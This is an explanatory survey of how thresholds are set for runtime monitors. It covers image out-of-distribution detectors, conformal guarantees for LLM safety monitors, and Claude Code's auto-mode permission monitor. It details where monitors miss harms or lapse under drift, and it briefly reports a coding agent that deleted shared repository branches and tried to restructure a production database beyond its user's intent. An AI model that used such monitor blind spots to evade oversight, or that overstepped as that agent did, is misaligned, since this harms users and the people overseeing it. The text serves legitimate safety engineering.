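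Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first repeated the rarer examples in the calibration set to balance it before maximising F1. The second maximised the g-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, while the useful monitor above has one of 0.8. In their tests, rebalanced F1 caught more errors than the g-mean but also rejected more correct predictions. Both methods beat the 95% default on measures that balance catching errors against accepting correct predictions.

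Thresholds tuned on familiar images plus the target threat ranked highest. Adding the other eight threats to the calibration set removed this advantage, and once those eight were included, including the target as well made no significant difference.

When the threat was unknown, the best way to choose a threshold was to maximise the g-mean on familiar images alone. Dang and colleagues compared this with the best method that used unrelated threats, which added them to the familiar images and maximised rebalanced F1. Using familiar images alone did better on the g-mean, which it was tuned for, and did not differ significantly on F1, which favours the other method, so the result is reasonably secure. Collecting unrelated threats may therefore bring no benefit.

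The g-mean, however, ignores both the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error. In the earlier worked example with two normal curves, maximizing the g-mean would give the neutral threshold of 1.0, which does more than twice the harm of the best threshold. The g-mean is a sensible fallback only when nobody can estimate the base rate and the harm from errors.

### How the scores spread out

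One case shows why unrelated threats don't help. The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score was the Mahalanobis distance, and the threat was FGSM, an adversarial attack that changes every pixel slightly. Dang and colleagues picked this case because its thresholds differed so much, so the gaps are larger than usual.

| Calibration set | Measure maximised | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
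|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Rebalanced F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Familiar + target threat | Rebalanced F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Familiar + target threat | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Familiar + other threats | Rebalanced F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Familiar + other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

On familiar images, the network's errors are mostly ordinary confusions, and they score only a little higher than its correct predictions. The threshold is therefore fairly low, which is cautious. It works well here, probably because images altered by FGSM look so much like the originals.

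Adding eight other threats widens the range of scores for both correct predictions and errors. Some altered images get high scores even though the network still classifies them correctly. Maximising the g-mean then raises the threshold to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor misses 39% of the errors. Other attacks cause errors while barely changing an image's score, and maximising F1 lowers the threshold to catch them. The same data can therefore lead to a threshold that is too high or too low, depending on the measure.

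The experiments used small images and networks that were already old in 2024, and the statistical tests compare rankings, so they don't show the typical size of the gap. For FGSM, when the threshold was chosen using the g-mean, knowing the threat hardly improved on using familiar images alone. The advice to start from familiar data is useful partly because not knowing the threat can lower performance only slightly, but it can also lower it a lot, and an engineer can't tell in advance which case applies.

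### Wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs

Dang and colleagues counted a prediction as harmful if it was wrong, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. Much of the field instead tests whether a monitor can pick out unfamiliar images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that a monitor's goal should be to stop mistakes rather than to detect unfamiliar images.

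They argue in part that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they doubled, tripled and quadrupled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 test images, the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. No step marks the point at which the images become unfamiliar. It is much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, provided that somebody knows the right answer.

They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of which collection each image came from. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, because it accepted every familiar image, including those the network misclassified. With changed conditions and adversarial attacks, it missed more, and it also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

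The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is 93% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If half of the images show new classes, a perfect detector of new classes catches about 93% of all errors. If only one in 100 does, it catches 13%, because most errors are then on familiar images. At realistic base rates, detecting unfamiliar images does little to reduce total errors.

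The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs anyway is that nobody knows how often the network will be wrong on them. Whoever approved the network knew that it was wrong 7% of the time on ordinary inputs and could design the rest of the system around that. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) makes this argument about software agents that learn to act by trial and error. Training does not guarantee how an agent will behave outside its training conditions, so the agent should be able to recognise when it is outside them and defer or switch to a safe controller. An agent's actions also affect what it meets next, so one bad decision can lead it into even less familiar conditions.

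Their tests on a simulated lunar lander suggest that this is only partly achievable. Several of the eight detectors reliably identified corrupted sensor readings, but delayed readings and changes in how the lander responded to its controls remained hard to detect.

The choice between the two goals should depend on what an alarm does. If an alarm only discards one prediction before the monitor moves on to the next image, the monitor should target wrong predictions, because rejecting a correct one gains nothing. If an alarm stops the vehicle or calls a person, unfamiliarity matters in itself. For example, if a drone's camera is so overexposed that the network is right only 38% of the time, the drone should probably land, even if the latest prediction is correct.

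Sometimes neither kind of alarm is the best answer. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that handles the new images correctly to one that flags them all. Li and colleagues found that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images, a common way to improve detection, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

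### What the area under the curve leaves out

Most papers on these monitors report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but doesn't help anyone find it. All six rows of the table above, for example, have the same AUROC, 0.848.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, used imaginary detectors to illustrate the problem. Two of them separated familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, so both had an AUROC of 1. One left a wide gap between the two sets of scores, so almost any threshold in the middle would work, but the other left almost no gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors.

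They proposed a measure that penalises the second detector, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under false alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better, and the two perfect detectors score 0.05 and 0.43. The area under the false alarm curve is the average score of familiar images, and the area under the miss curve is one minus the average score of unfamiliar images. AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between the two averages. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.7, AUTC is 0.3 whether the two sets of scores overlap heavily or not at all. Stretching the scale of the scores also changes AUTC, even if the threshold is rescaled to match and every decision stays the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge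 this sensitivity. AUTC is useful as a warning alongside AUROC, but it is a poor replacement for it.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' more important recommendation is to use a single threshold for all collections of unfamiliar images, chosen without any of the test data. Researchers often set a separate threshold for each collection, but an operator wouldn't know which collection to expect.

Fixed-rate measures come closer to this, since they give the miss rate at a stated false alarm rate. Readers need to check the definition, though, because it varies between papers. In some, "FPR at 95%" is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar ones do. In others, it is the share of familiar images flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Setting a threshold the second way requires already having the unfamiliar images.

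Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a hardware monitor that checks eight simple statistics, such as the contrast of the image and the network's confidence, against their normal ranges. When set to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar images, the monitor flagged only 13.6% of images of house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. At the same false-alarm rate, a Mahalanobis distance computed from those eight statistics flagged 4.9%, and adding more than 200 other measurements of the network's activity raised this to only 5.4%.

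One of the eight statistics measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across the classes. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.836. If the scores for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers followed normal curves of equal spread, that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 17% at a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 2.8%. The network spreads its probability as evenly on some hard CIFAR-10 images as on any house number. These images make up the top 1% of CIFAR-10 scores, where the threshold has to be set for a 1% false alarm rate.

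TERMon has to fit on a small chip and monitors a small network, so larger systems may well do better. But the gap between AUROC and performance at a strict threshold also occurs in larger systems and outside image classification. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.999 but was inaccurate at its fixed threshold of 0.5.

A low detection rate can be enough if the problem lasts. TERMon raises an alarm when it flags at least two of the last three images. If images are independent, a monitor that flags 13.6% of unfamiliar images and 1% of normal ones would raise an alarm on 5% of unfamiliar groups of three and 0.03% of normal groups. Over 33 separate groups, the chance of at least one alarm is about 82% if every image is unfamiliar and about 1% if every image is normal. Successive frames from a real camera resemble each other, so the true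 benefit will be smaller. The rule also doesn't help detect a single strange image.

### Setting the threshold when data drift

Many monitors still get their thresholds from labelled data that resemble the training set. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) offers a choice between the threshold with the best F1 on such data and one with a statistical guarantee on the detection rate. (Monitors for language models use similar guarantees.)

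*DetectViT* (2026), a method for finding images that carry a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, needs fewer labels. It sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average score of 64 or 128 clean images from unrelated collections, which should flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images if the scores follow a normal distribution. This is consistent with Dang and colleagues, because the unrelated images here are examples of harmless inputs, not of threats. But 64 images give only a rough estimate of such a high threshold, and sampling error alone could easily put the true false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.35%.

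*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) sets a new threshold for every batch of images, at the point that splits the scores into the two most compact groups. This adapts quickly when a batch contains two groups. But if every image is familiar and the scores form one normal curve, the rule would cut the curve in the middle and flag half the batch.

Keeping an old threshold is also risky. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this risk in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set to give 10% false alarms on training data gave 19.4% on new data supposedly from the same source.

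Detectors that update themselves can fail much more badly. Some keep a memory of the inputs that looked most unfamiliar and compare later inputs with it. When unfamiliar inputs are rare and come in bursts, the detector fills its memory with slightly odd familiar inputs during the long gaps between bursts. These make similar inputs look unfamiliar, so the detector stores more of them. Balachandran found that over 90% of the stored inputs ended up being familiar ones, and that AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. The remedy was to judge each candidate for the memory against a fixed set of familiar examples.

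Balachandran also proved a limit on what any method can do without labels. In one imaginary world, no threats arrive, but ordinary inputs have drifted and more of them look odd. In another, ordinary inputs have stayed the same, and threats that look exactly like the odd ones have joined them. The unlabelled stream is identical in both worlds, so a monitor must treat them alike. If it has to keep false alarms at or below a rate α in the first world, and threats make up a share π of the stream in the second, it can detect at most

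α / [π + α(1 − π)]

of the threats. With a 10% limit on false alarms and threats at 5% of the stream, odd inputs make up 14.5% of the second world. The monitor may flag only 10% of the stream, so it catches at most 69% of the threats. With a 1% limit, it catches at most 17%.

This is a worst case, since many threats do not look exactly like odd familiar inputs. But it means that retuning cannot replace checking some of the flagged cases. A person who labels even a small sample can find out which of the two situations the monitor is in.

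Examples of unfamiliar data can also mislead a designer who uses them to build the score itself. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared two tests of such scores. The usual test uses new images from the collection used to tune the score, while theirs used a collection left out of the tuning. For one flexible method on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.95 on the usual test and 0.75 on theirs, below the 0.81 of an untuned score. The method had learned to recognise particular collections of images instead of novelty.

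Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection caused no such loss. That is encouraging for anyone choosing just one number, but Lee and Kang measured how well the scores ranked images, not how well a threshold worked on other data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, avoid the problem by tuning on the network's training data. Their method consistently beat simpler alternatives for detectors with many adjustable parameters and roughly matched them for detectors with few.

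### Whether a monitor can detect any novelty

Better scores and larger networks help, but several theorems rule out a detector that works on everything. *GradPCA* (2025), for example, proves that for any detector and any set of familiar data, there is some kind of unfamiliar data on which the detector does no better than guessing.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance as it gets more examples. They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, and sometimes even if they can't. They concluded that different settings need different detectors and that nobody should expect a universal one.

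Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, conclude less pessimistically that detection is possible if a gap of known width separates familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They agree that a lack of overlap is not enough, because unfamiliar inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. With a known gap, the monitor can accept inputs within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. If the familiar data also stay within a region of limited size, a designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

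That result suggests why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images may be of a completely different kind. But the gap has to exist in the features that the monitor uses. A network that never learned to tell dogs from cats has no gap between them, however different they look to a person. Scaling up reduces this problem slowly. Li and colleagues tested a network with internet-scale training on unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. Even a classifier that used the network's features and was trained on examples of both kinds of image fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

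A threshold set on familiar data can therefore protect against unfamiliar inputs that are far from the training data. For unfamiliar inputs that are close to it, someone has to anticipate the threat. A drone maker who expects fog and lens glare can collect images of both and tune a monitor for each, which avoids the dilution that Dang and colleagues found when they mixed many threats together. But the maker may not think to collect images of a power line that looks like the edge of a road.

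## Monitors for language models: guaranteed false alarm rates and when the guarantee lapses

An engineer who sets an image monitor to pass 95% of familiar pictures can only estimate that 95% of later ones will pass too. Some monitors for language models come with a proof that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. The proof holds for any score the monitor uses, even a poor one. But it assumes that future conversations resemble those used to set the threshold, so the guarantee lapses when an unfamiliar kind of conversation arrives.

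A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a monitor has a chance to stop a harmful answer before the user has read all of it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple design in which a second model, the verifier, scores how likely the output so far is to be safe. It does this at every step, which may be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The monitor raises an alarm when the score first falls below a threshold, λ, so a higher λ produces more alarms.

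### Two risks for a whole conversation

Schirmer and colleagues define the monitor's two risks as follows:

- false alarm risk = P(the score falls below λ at some step, given that the output is safe)
- missed detection risk = P(the score never falls below λ, given that the output is unsafe)

Both definitions count a whole sequence once, however many steps it has. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a monitor flagging 5% of harmless steps will flag about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if the steps are independent.

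Setting λ on whole sequences avoids this problem. A sequence triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so calibration requires only the lowest score from each sequence. The problem still arises across conversations, because each additional harmless conversation is another chance for a false alarm to interrupt the user.

### How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Schirmer and colleagues set λ with conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, the operator does the following:

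1. Collect n sequences that somebody has labelled safe.
2. Run the verifier on each and record its lowest score.
3. For each possible λ, work out R(λ), the share of the n sequences that the monitor would flag.
4. Choose the highest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1/(n + 1) comes from counting the next safe sequence as a false alarm, which makes the rule more cautious when n is small. If the monitor would flag k of the n sequences, the condition simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

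With 199 safe sequences and a 5% limit, (k + 1)/200 can be at most 0.05, so the monitor may flag at most nine of them. The operator sorts the lowest score from each sequence and sets λ to the tenth smallest.

This works because, if the next safe sequence and the other 199 all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from most to least suspicious. It triggers an alarm only if it is among the ten most suspicious, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the verifier.

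The guarantee depends on the new sequence being equally likely to have any rank. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the sequences, including the new one, would not change the probability of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues use it in a single step of their proof, to show that if we know all n + 1 sequences but not which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one. Independent samples from an unchanging stream meet this condition.

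### An average guarantee and a stricter one

The 5% limit applies to the average false alarm rate across the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. With 199 sequences, there is a 46% chance that the actual false alarm rate at the chosen threshold is above 5%. In 95% of cases, the rate will be between about 2.4% and 8.4%.

A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share δ of possible calibration sets. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate at each λ, then chooses the highest λ whose bound is within the limit. With δ at 5% and Gao's bound, the monitor could flag only four of the 199 sequences instead of nine. (Schirmer and colleagues use a different bound.) At the lower λ, the monitor also catches fewer unsafe outputs.

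The stricter version also needs more data. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs at least 19 safe sequences and the strict one needs 59. For a 0.1% limit, which a busy service might want, the minimums are 999 and 2,995. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for even a strict 10% limit, so the procedure set no finite threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao points out that the resulting false alarm rate of zero was not a success.

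### Tests on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues first monitored step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, treating wrong answers as unsafe. Of the two models they monitored, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. They then monitored two collections of harmful exchanges. One contained conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and the other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges.

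They compared the fixed threshold with the e-valuator, a monitor based on sequential hypothesis testing. At each step, the e-valuator estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be if the output were unsafe than if it were safe. For a 5% limit, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If the ratio is exact, its expected value for a safe output is 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. In practice, designers have to estimate the ratio by training a separate classifier for each step. A second version replaces the cut-off of 20 with one calibrated on safe sequences.

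Both ways of calibrating λ kept false alarms within their limits in all the tests. The original e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, presumably because its estimated ratios were wrong. It also had the highest detection rate at strict limits, but partly because it raised more false alarms than allowed. The calibrated e-valuator and the strict version of the fixed threshold detected about the same number of wrong solutions.

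The fixed threshold raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because each monitor's average covers only the failures it caught, and a monitor that catches only obvious failures will look fast. Still, the fixed threshold did well enough that the extra classifiers are hard to justify on this evidence.

The choice of verifier made more difference than the choice of rule. On FineHarm, where the verifier was a model trained to spot harm in that collection, the monitors detected nearly all the harmful outputs. On the multi-turn conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, they detected fewer than 80%. The two collections also differ in difficulty, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap.

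In a test on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues isolated the verifier's effect by replacing its score with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. The false alarm rate still stayed within the limit, because calibration can set a threshold correctly even on a score that contains little information.

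### What an unfamiliar conversation does to the guarantee

Suppose novelists start asking a chatbot how a fictional poisoner would escape notice. The calibration set contains nothing similar, so the scores of these harmless conversations are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. If half of these conversations score below λ, the monitor flags half of them, but the formula's result stays the same because it uses only the calibration conversations.

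Even before any change, the 5% limit applied to the average across all conversations, not to each kind of conversation. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read only the visible text flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases that involved the messaging service Slack. Two alarms are too few to prove a pattern, but the average rate can be low even when the rate for one group of users is high.

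Several recent tests measured how much the false alarm rate can change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a guardrail for AI agents that raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases. If those cases had been independent and typical of later ones, the true rate would probably have been below 1.6%. On new kinds of harmless task, the measured rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another.

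Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the threshold using real users' prompts, which brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%. But with one of the models, the detector's average detection rate fell from 97% to 57%, and it missed some types of attack almost entirely. It had reached 97% only with a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

The guarantee can also lapse when the model changes, even if the users stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, updating the model while keeping the prompts and the threshold fixed. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, so a team that checked only that number would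 have missed the problem. Smaller changes may matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the randomness of a model's output, or the precision of its stored numbers, can invalidate a calibration.

A changed model is relatively easy to deal with. Shire and Kim restored the false alarm rate by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold, which needed no new labels. An operator can do this after every update, but it doesn't help with kinds of conversation that are missing from the stored prompts.

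### A limit on false alarms does not limit new harms

The calibration described so far uses only safe sequences, so it can cap only false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that a cap on false alarms does not bound the rate of missed unsafe outputs. If the verifier scored a new kind of harmful text as especially safe, the monitor would almost never flag it, even though the false alarm guarantee would still hold.

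Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit misses rather than false alarms. The operator collects unsafe sequences and chooses the lowest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit, where k is now the number of unsafe sequences missed. This worked on the mathematical problems, but strict limits on misses caused many false alarms.

This second guarantee also assumes exchangeability, in this case between past and future harms. That assumption is harder to believe, because people who want harmful answers adapt, as network intruders do. An operator can limit misses only for the kinds of harm already in its collection.

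A monitor can still miss many harmful inputs after its threshold is calibrated on the right kind of harmless input. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes safety classifiers that were calibrated on ordinary chat and then applied to robot instructions, some of which were dangerous only by implication. The researchers reset the thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions. Even when they let each classifier flag seven of these, the classifiers missed between 13% and 62% of the implied harms. The classifiers needed to score that kind of harm better, which resetting a threshold doesn't do.

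### Reweighting the calibration data

If the mix of conversations has changed but the distribution of scores within each kind has not, the operator can reweight the calibration set. If programming conversations make up 10% of the set but 30% of current traffic, for example, each programming example should count three times and every other example about 0.78 times. With these uneven weights, 199 examples give an estimate only about as precise as 138 equally weighted ones would.

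To reweight the scores, the operator has to know how much more common each kind of conversation has become and have examples of every kind. Reweighting fails for entirely new kinds of conversation because they have no scores to reweight.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested an automatic version that gives more weight to past prompts similar to the current one and relies on the most recent prompts when none are similar. They combined it with a threshold that adjusts in response to its own errors. This adjustment accounted for most of the effect. At equal strictness, adding the weights changed the error rate after a shift by about half a percentage point at most.

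### Thresholds that adapt to errors

An adaptive conformal threshold replaces the fixed limit with a working limit, which the monitor updates after each case. For false alarms, the rule is

new working limit = old working limit + γ × (target − error)

where the error is 1 if the monitor flagged a harmless conversation and 0 if it passed one, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 5% target and γ = 0.02, each false alarm lowers the working limit by 1.9 percentage points and each correct pass raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one harmless conversation in 20 triggers an alarm.

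This rule does not require exchangeable data. Opoku and Banahene restate a known proof that, for any stream of data, the average error rate after T cases lies within (0.95 + γ)/(γT) of a 5% target. With γ = 0.02, this bound is 4.9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.5 after 10,000. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, the error rate can far exceed 5% during a short burst of unfamiliar conversations without violating it.

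The rule can also switch the monitor off. Starting from 5%, three false alarms in a row lower the working limit to −0.7%. The monitor then flags nothing, harmful or not, for at least the next seven harmless conversations. A smaller γ makes this less likely but slows the response to real changes. Anyone using such a rule for safety should set a minimum sensitivity for the monitor, even though that gives up the guarantee on false alarms.

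In tests, adapting the threshold works well when change is gradual. Opoku and Banahene had a small language model continue 4,000 prompts whose toxicity changed in stages, and aimed for 10% of the outputs to exceed a predicted level of toxicity. With a fixed threshold, 13.3% exceeded it. With the adaptive methods, close to 10% did.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found the same on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names, where the aim was to limit errors among the answers the system released. As the data drifted over time, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 configurations and an adaptive one in only 1. But when Kotte switched to a different dataset, both missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases.

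This is partly because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new inputs, so even with a perfect score, a system would have to withhold at least a third of answers to get errors down to 10% of those released. The adaptive system also received correctness labels only for the answers it released. Kotte proves that no method with such limited feedback can guarantee the target under arbitrary change, unless it releases nothing. A version that also received labels for withheld answers had no violations in the same 16 cases, because it withheld whatever it could not certify.

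### Thresholds that people update

Most chatbot operators don't learn automatically whether a conversation was harmful, so somebody has to check. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that uses human checks while limiting misses. In the paper, a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts as familiar, which is a miss for a monitor meant to catch such inputs.

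The system begins by sending every input to a person, who labels it familiar or unfamiliar. It uses these labels to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs that would pass at each threshold. It adds a safety margin to each estimate, which shrinks as labels accumulate, then chooses the least strict threshold that keeps the total within the limit. From then on, people check every flagged input and a random 20% of those that pass. The system counts each unfamiliar input found in that 20% five times to account for those that nobody checked.

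Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that, if the distribution of unfamiliar inputs doesn't change, this keeps the miss rate within the limit with high probability at all times once enough labels have arrived. In their experiments on simulated scores and images, it kept the miss rate below 5%, while the usual threshold, which passes 95% of familiar inputs, missed far more than that.

The main drawback is the amount of labelling required. When a fifth of the simulated inputs were unfamiliar, people had to label about 1,800 inputs before the system could pass anything by itself. When one in 40 was unfamiliar, they had to label about 14,200. Both totals include roughly 350 unfamiliar inputs. At that rate, if a threat occurs once in 1,000 conversations, people would first have to read about 350,000 conversations, nearly all harmless and many private. The method therefore suits a hospital that sees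 unusual scans every day much better than a chatbot company looking for an extremely rare threat.

The guarantee also lapses if a new type of unfamiliar input replaces the old one, because the old labels then describe the wrong inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest using only the most recent labels. In their tests, the system detected a change sooner with a window of 5,000 unfamiliar examples than with one of 10,000, but the safety margin was wider, so people had to check more familiar inputs. For critical uses, they suggest discarding the old labels as soon as the system detects a change and sending every input to people again. Some of the new inputs will still pass unchecked before the system detects the change.

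## A permission monitor for coding agents: Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent's commands take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until somebody reads it. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer and on any server the programmer can reach from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents, including one in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it tried to restructure a production database (one that a live service depends on). In both cases, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had intended.

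In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. The monitor replaces a person who approves each action.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, which it calls approval fatigue. By August the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

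If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Almost half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore to have no monitor.

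### A fast stage and a slow stage

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later. The monitor, which is itself a language model, reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The monitor has two stages. The fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it clears an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the slow stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, reasons through the case and makes the decision. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold largely through the wording of the instructions. To adjust it, an engineer has to rewrite the instruction and measure the errors again, whereas with the calibrated monitors for chatbots, an engineer can sort a list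 of scores and pick the tenth smallest.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because they could lead the monitor to a bad decision, and the results of the agent's commands because they may contain hostile text. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

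When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. A run of blocks therefore suggests either that the agent keeps overreaching or that the monitor lacks context about the environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, missing context is usually the cause.

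### Places the monitor doesn't know

Auto mode uses a list of trusted destinations to identify unfamiliar ones, whereas image classifiers have no reliable way to detect unfamiliar pictures. By default, the monitor trusts the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of that repository that were set up when the session began. Everything else counts as external, including the company's other repositories, cloud storage and internal websites. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the monitor treats any unlisted destination as a place where stolen data might go. If the agent connects the repository to a new online copy during the session, that copy is external too, so the agent can't expand its own list of trusted destinations.

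The rule blocks actions that involve an unfamiliar destination and could do harm. For example, the agent may read a web page on an unlisted site, but it may not send sensitive data there.

When a company first adopts the tool, the monitor raises many false alarms because it doesn't recognise any of the company's internal services. Anthropic says pushes to the company's own repositories are among the most common false alarms, and advises administrators to list those repositories first. Administrators write the entries in ordinary sentences, as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer. Listing a storage service lets the agent send data there but not delete what is already stored.

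The monitor treats some unknowns more leniently. It assumes that a repository is private unless its name, its host or something earlier in the conversation suggests otherwise, so confidential code could reach a public repository that looks private. It also recognises production servers partly by cues in their names, such as "prod", so one named after a planet may not get extra protection until somebody lists it.

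OpenAI handles unfamiliar destinations differently when its own staff use its coding agent, Codex. The agent may contact expected sites, may not contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). This defers the decision to a person, whereas auto mode blocks first and involves a person only after repeated blocks. Deferral is more convenient when an unfamiliar site turns out to be legitimate, but it brings back some of the approval requests that people had stopped reading.

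### What the slow stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

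The slow stage reviews only what the fast stage flags, so it can cancel alarms but never add any. It cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms on overreaching actions.

Using both stages works better than only raising the fast stage's threshold. If the scores followed the normal curves described earlier, raising that threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4% would have made the fast stage miss about 41% of overreaching actions. The two stages together missed 17%, so the extra reasoning appears to improve sensitivity as well as move the threshold.

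The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the rate doesn't cover overreach that nobody noticed.

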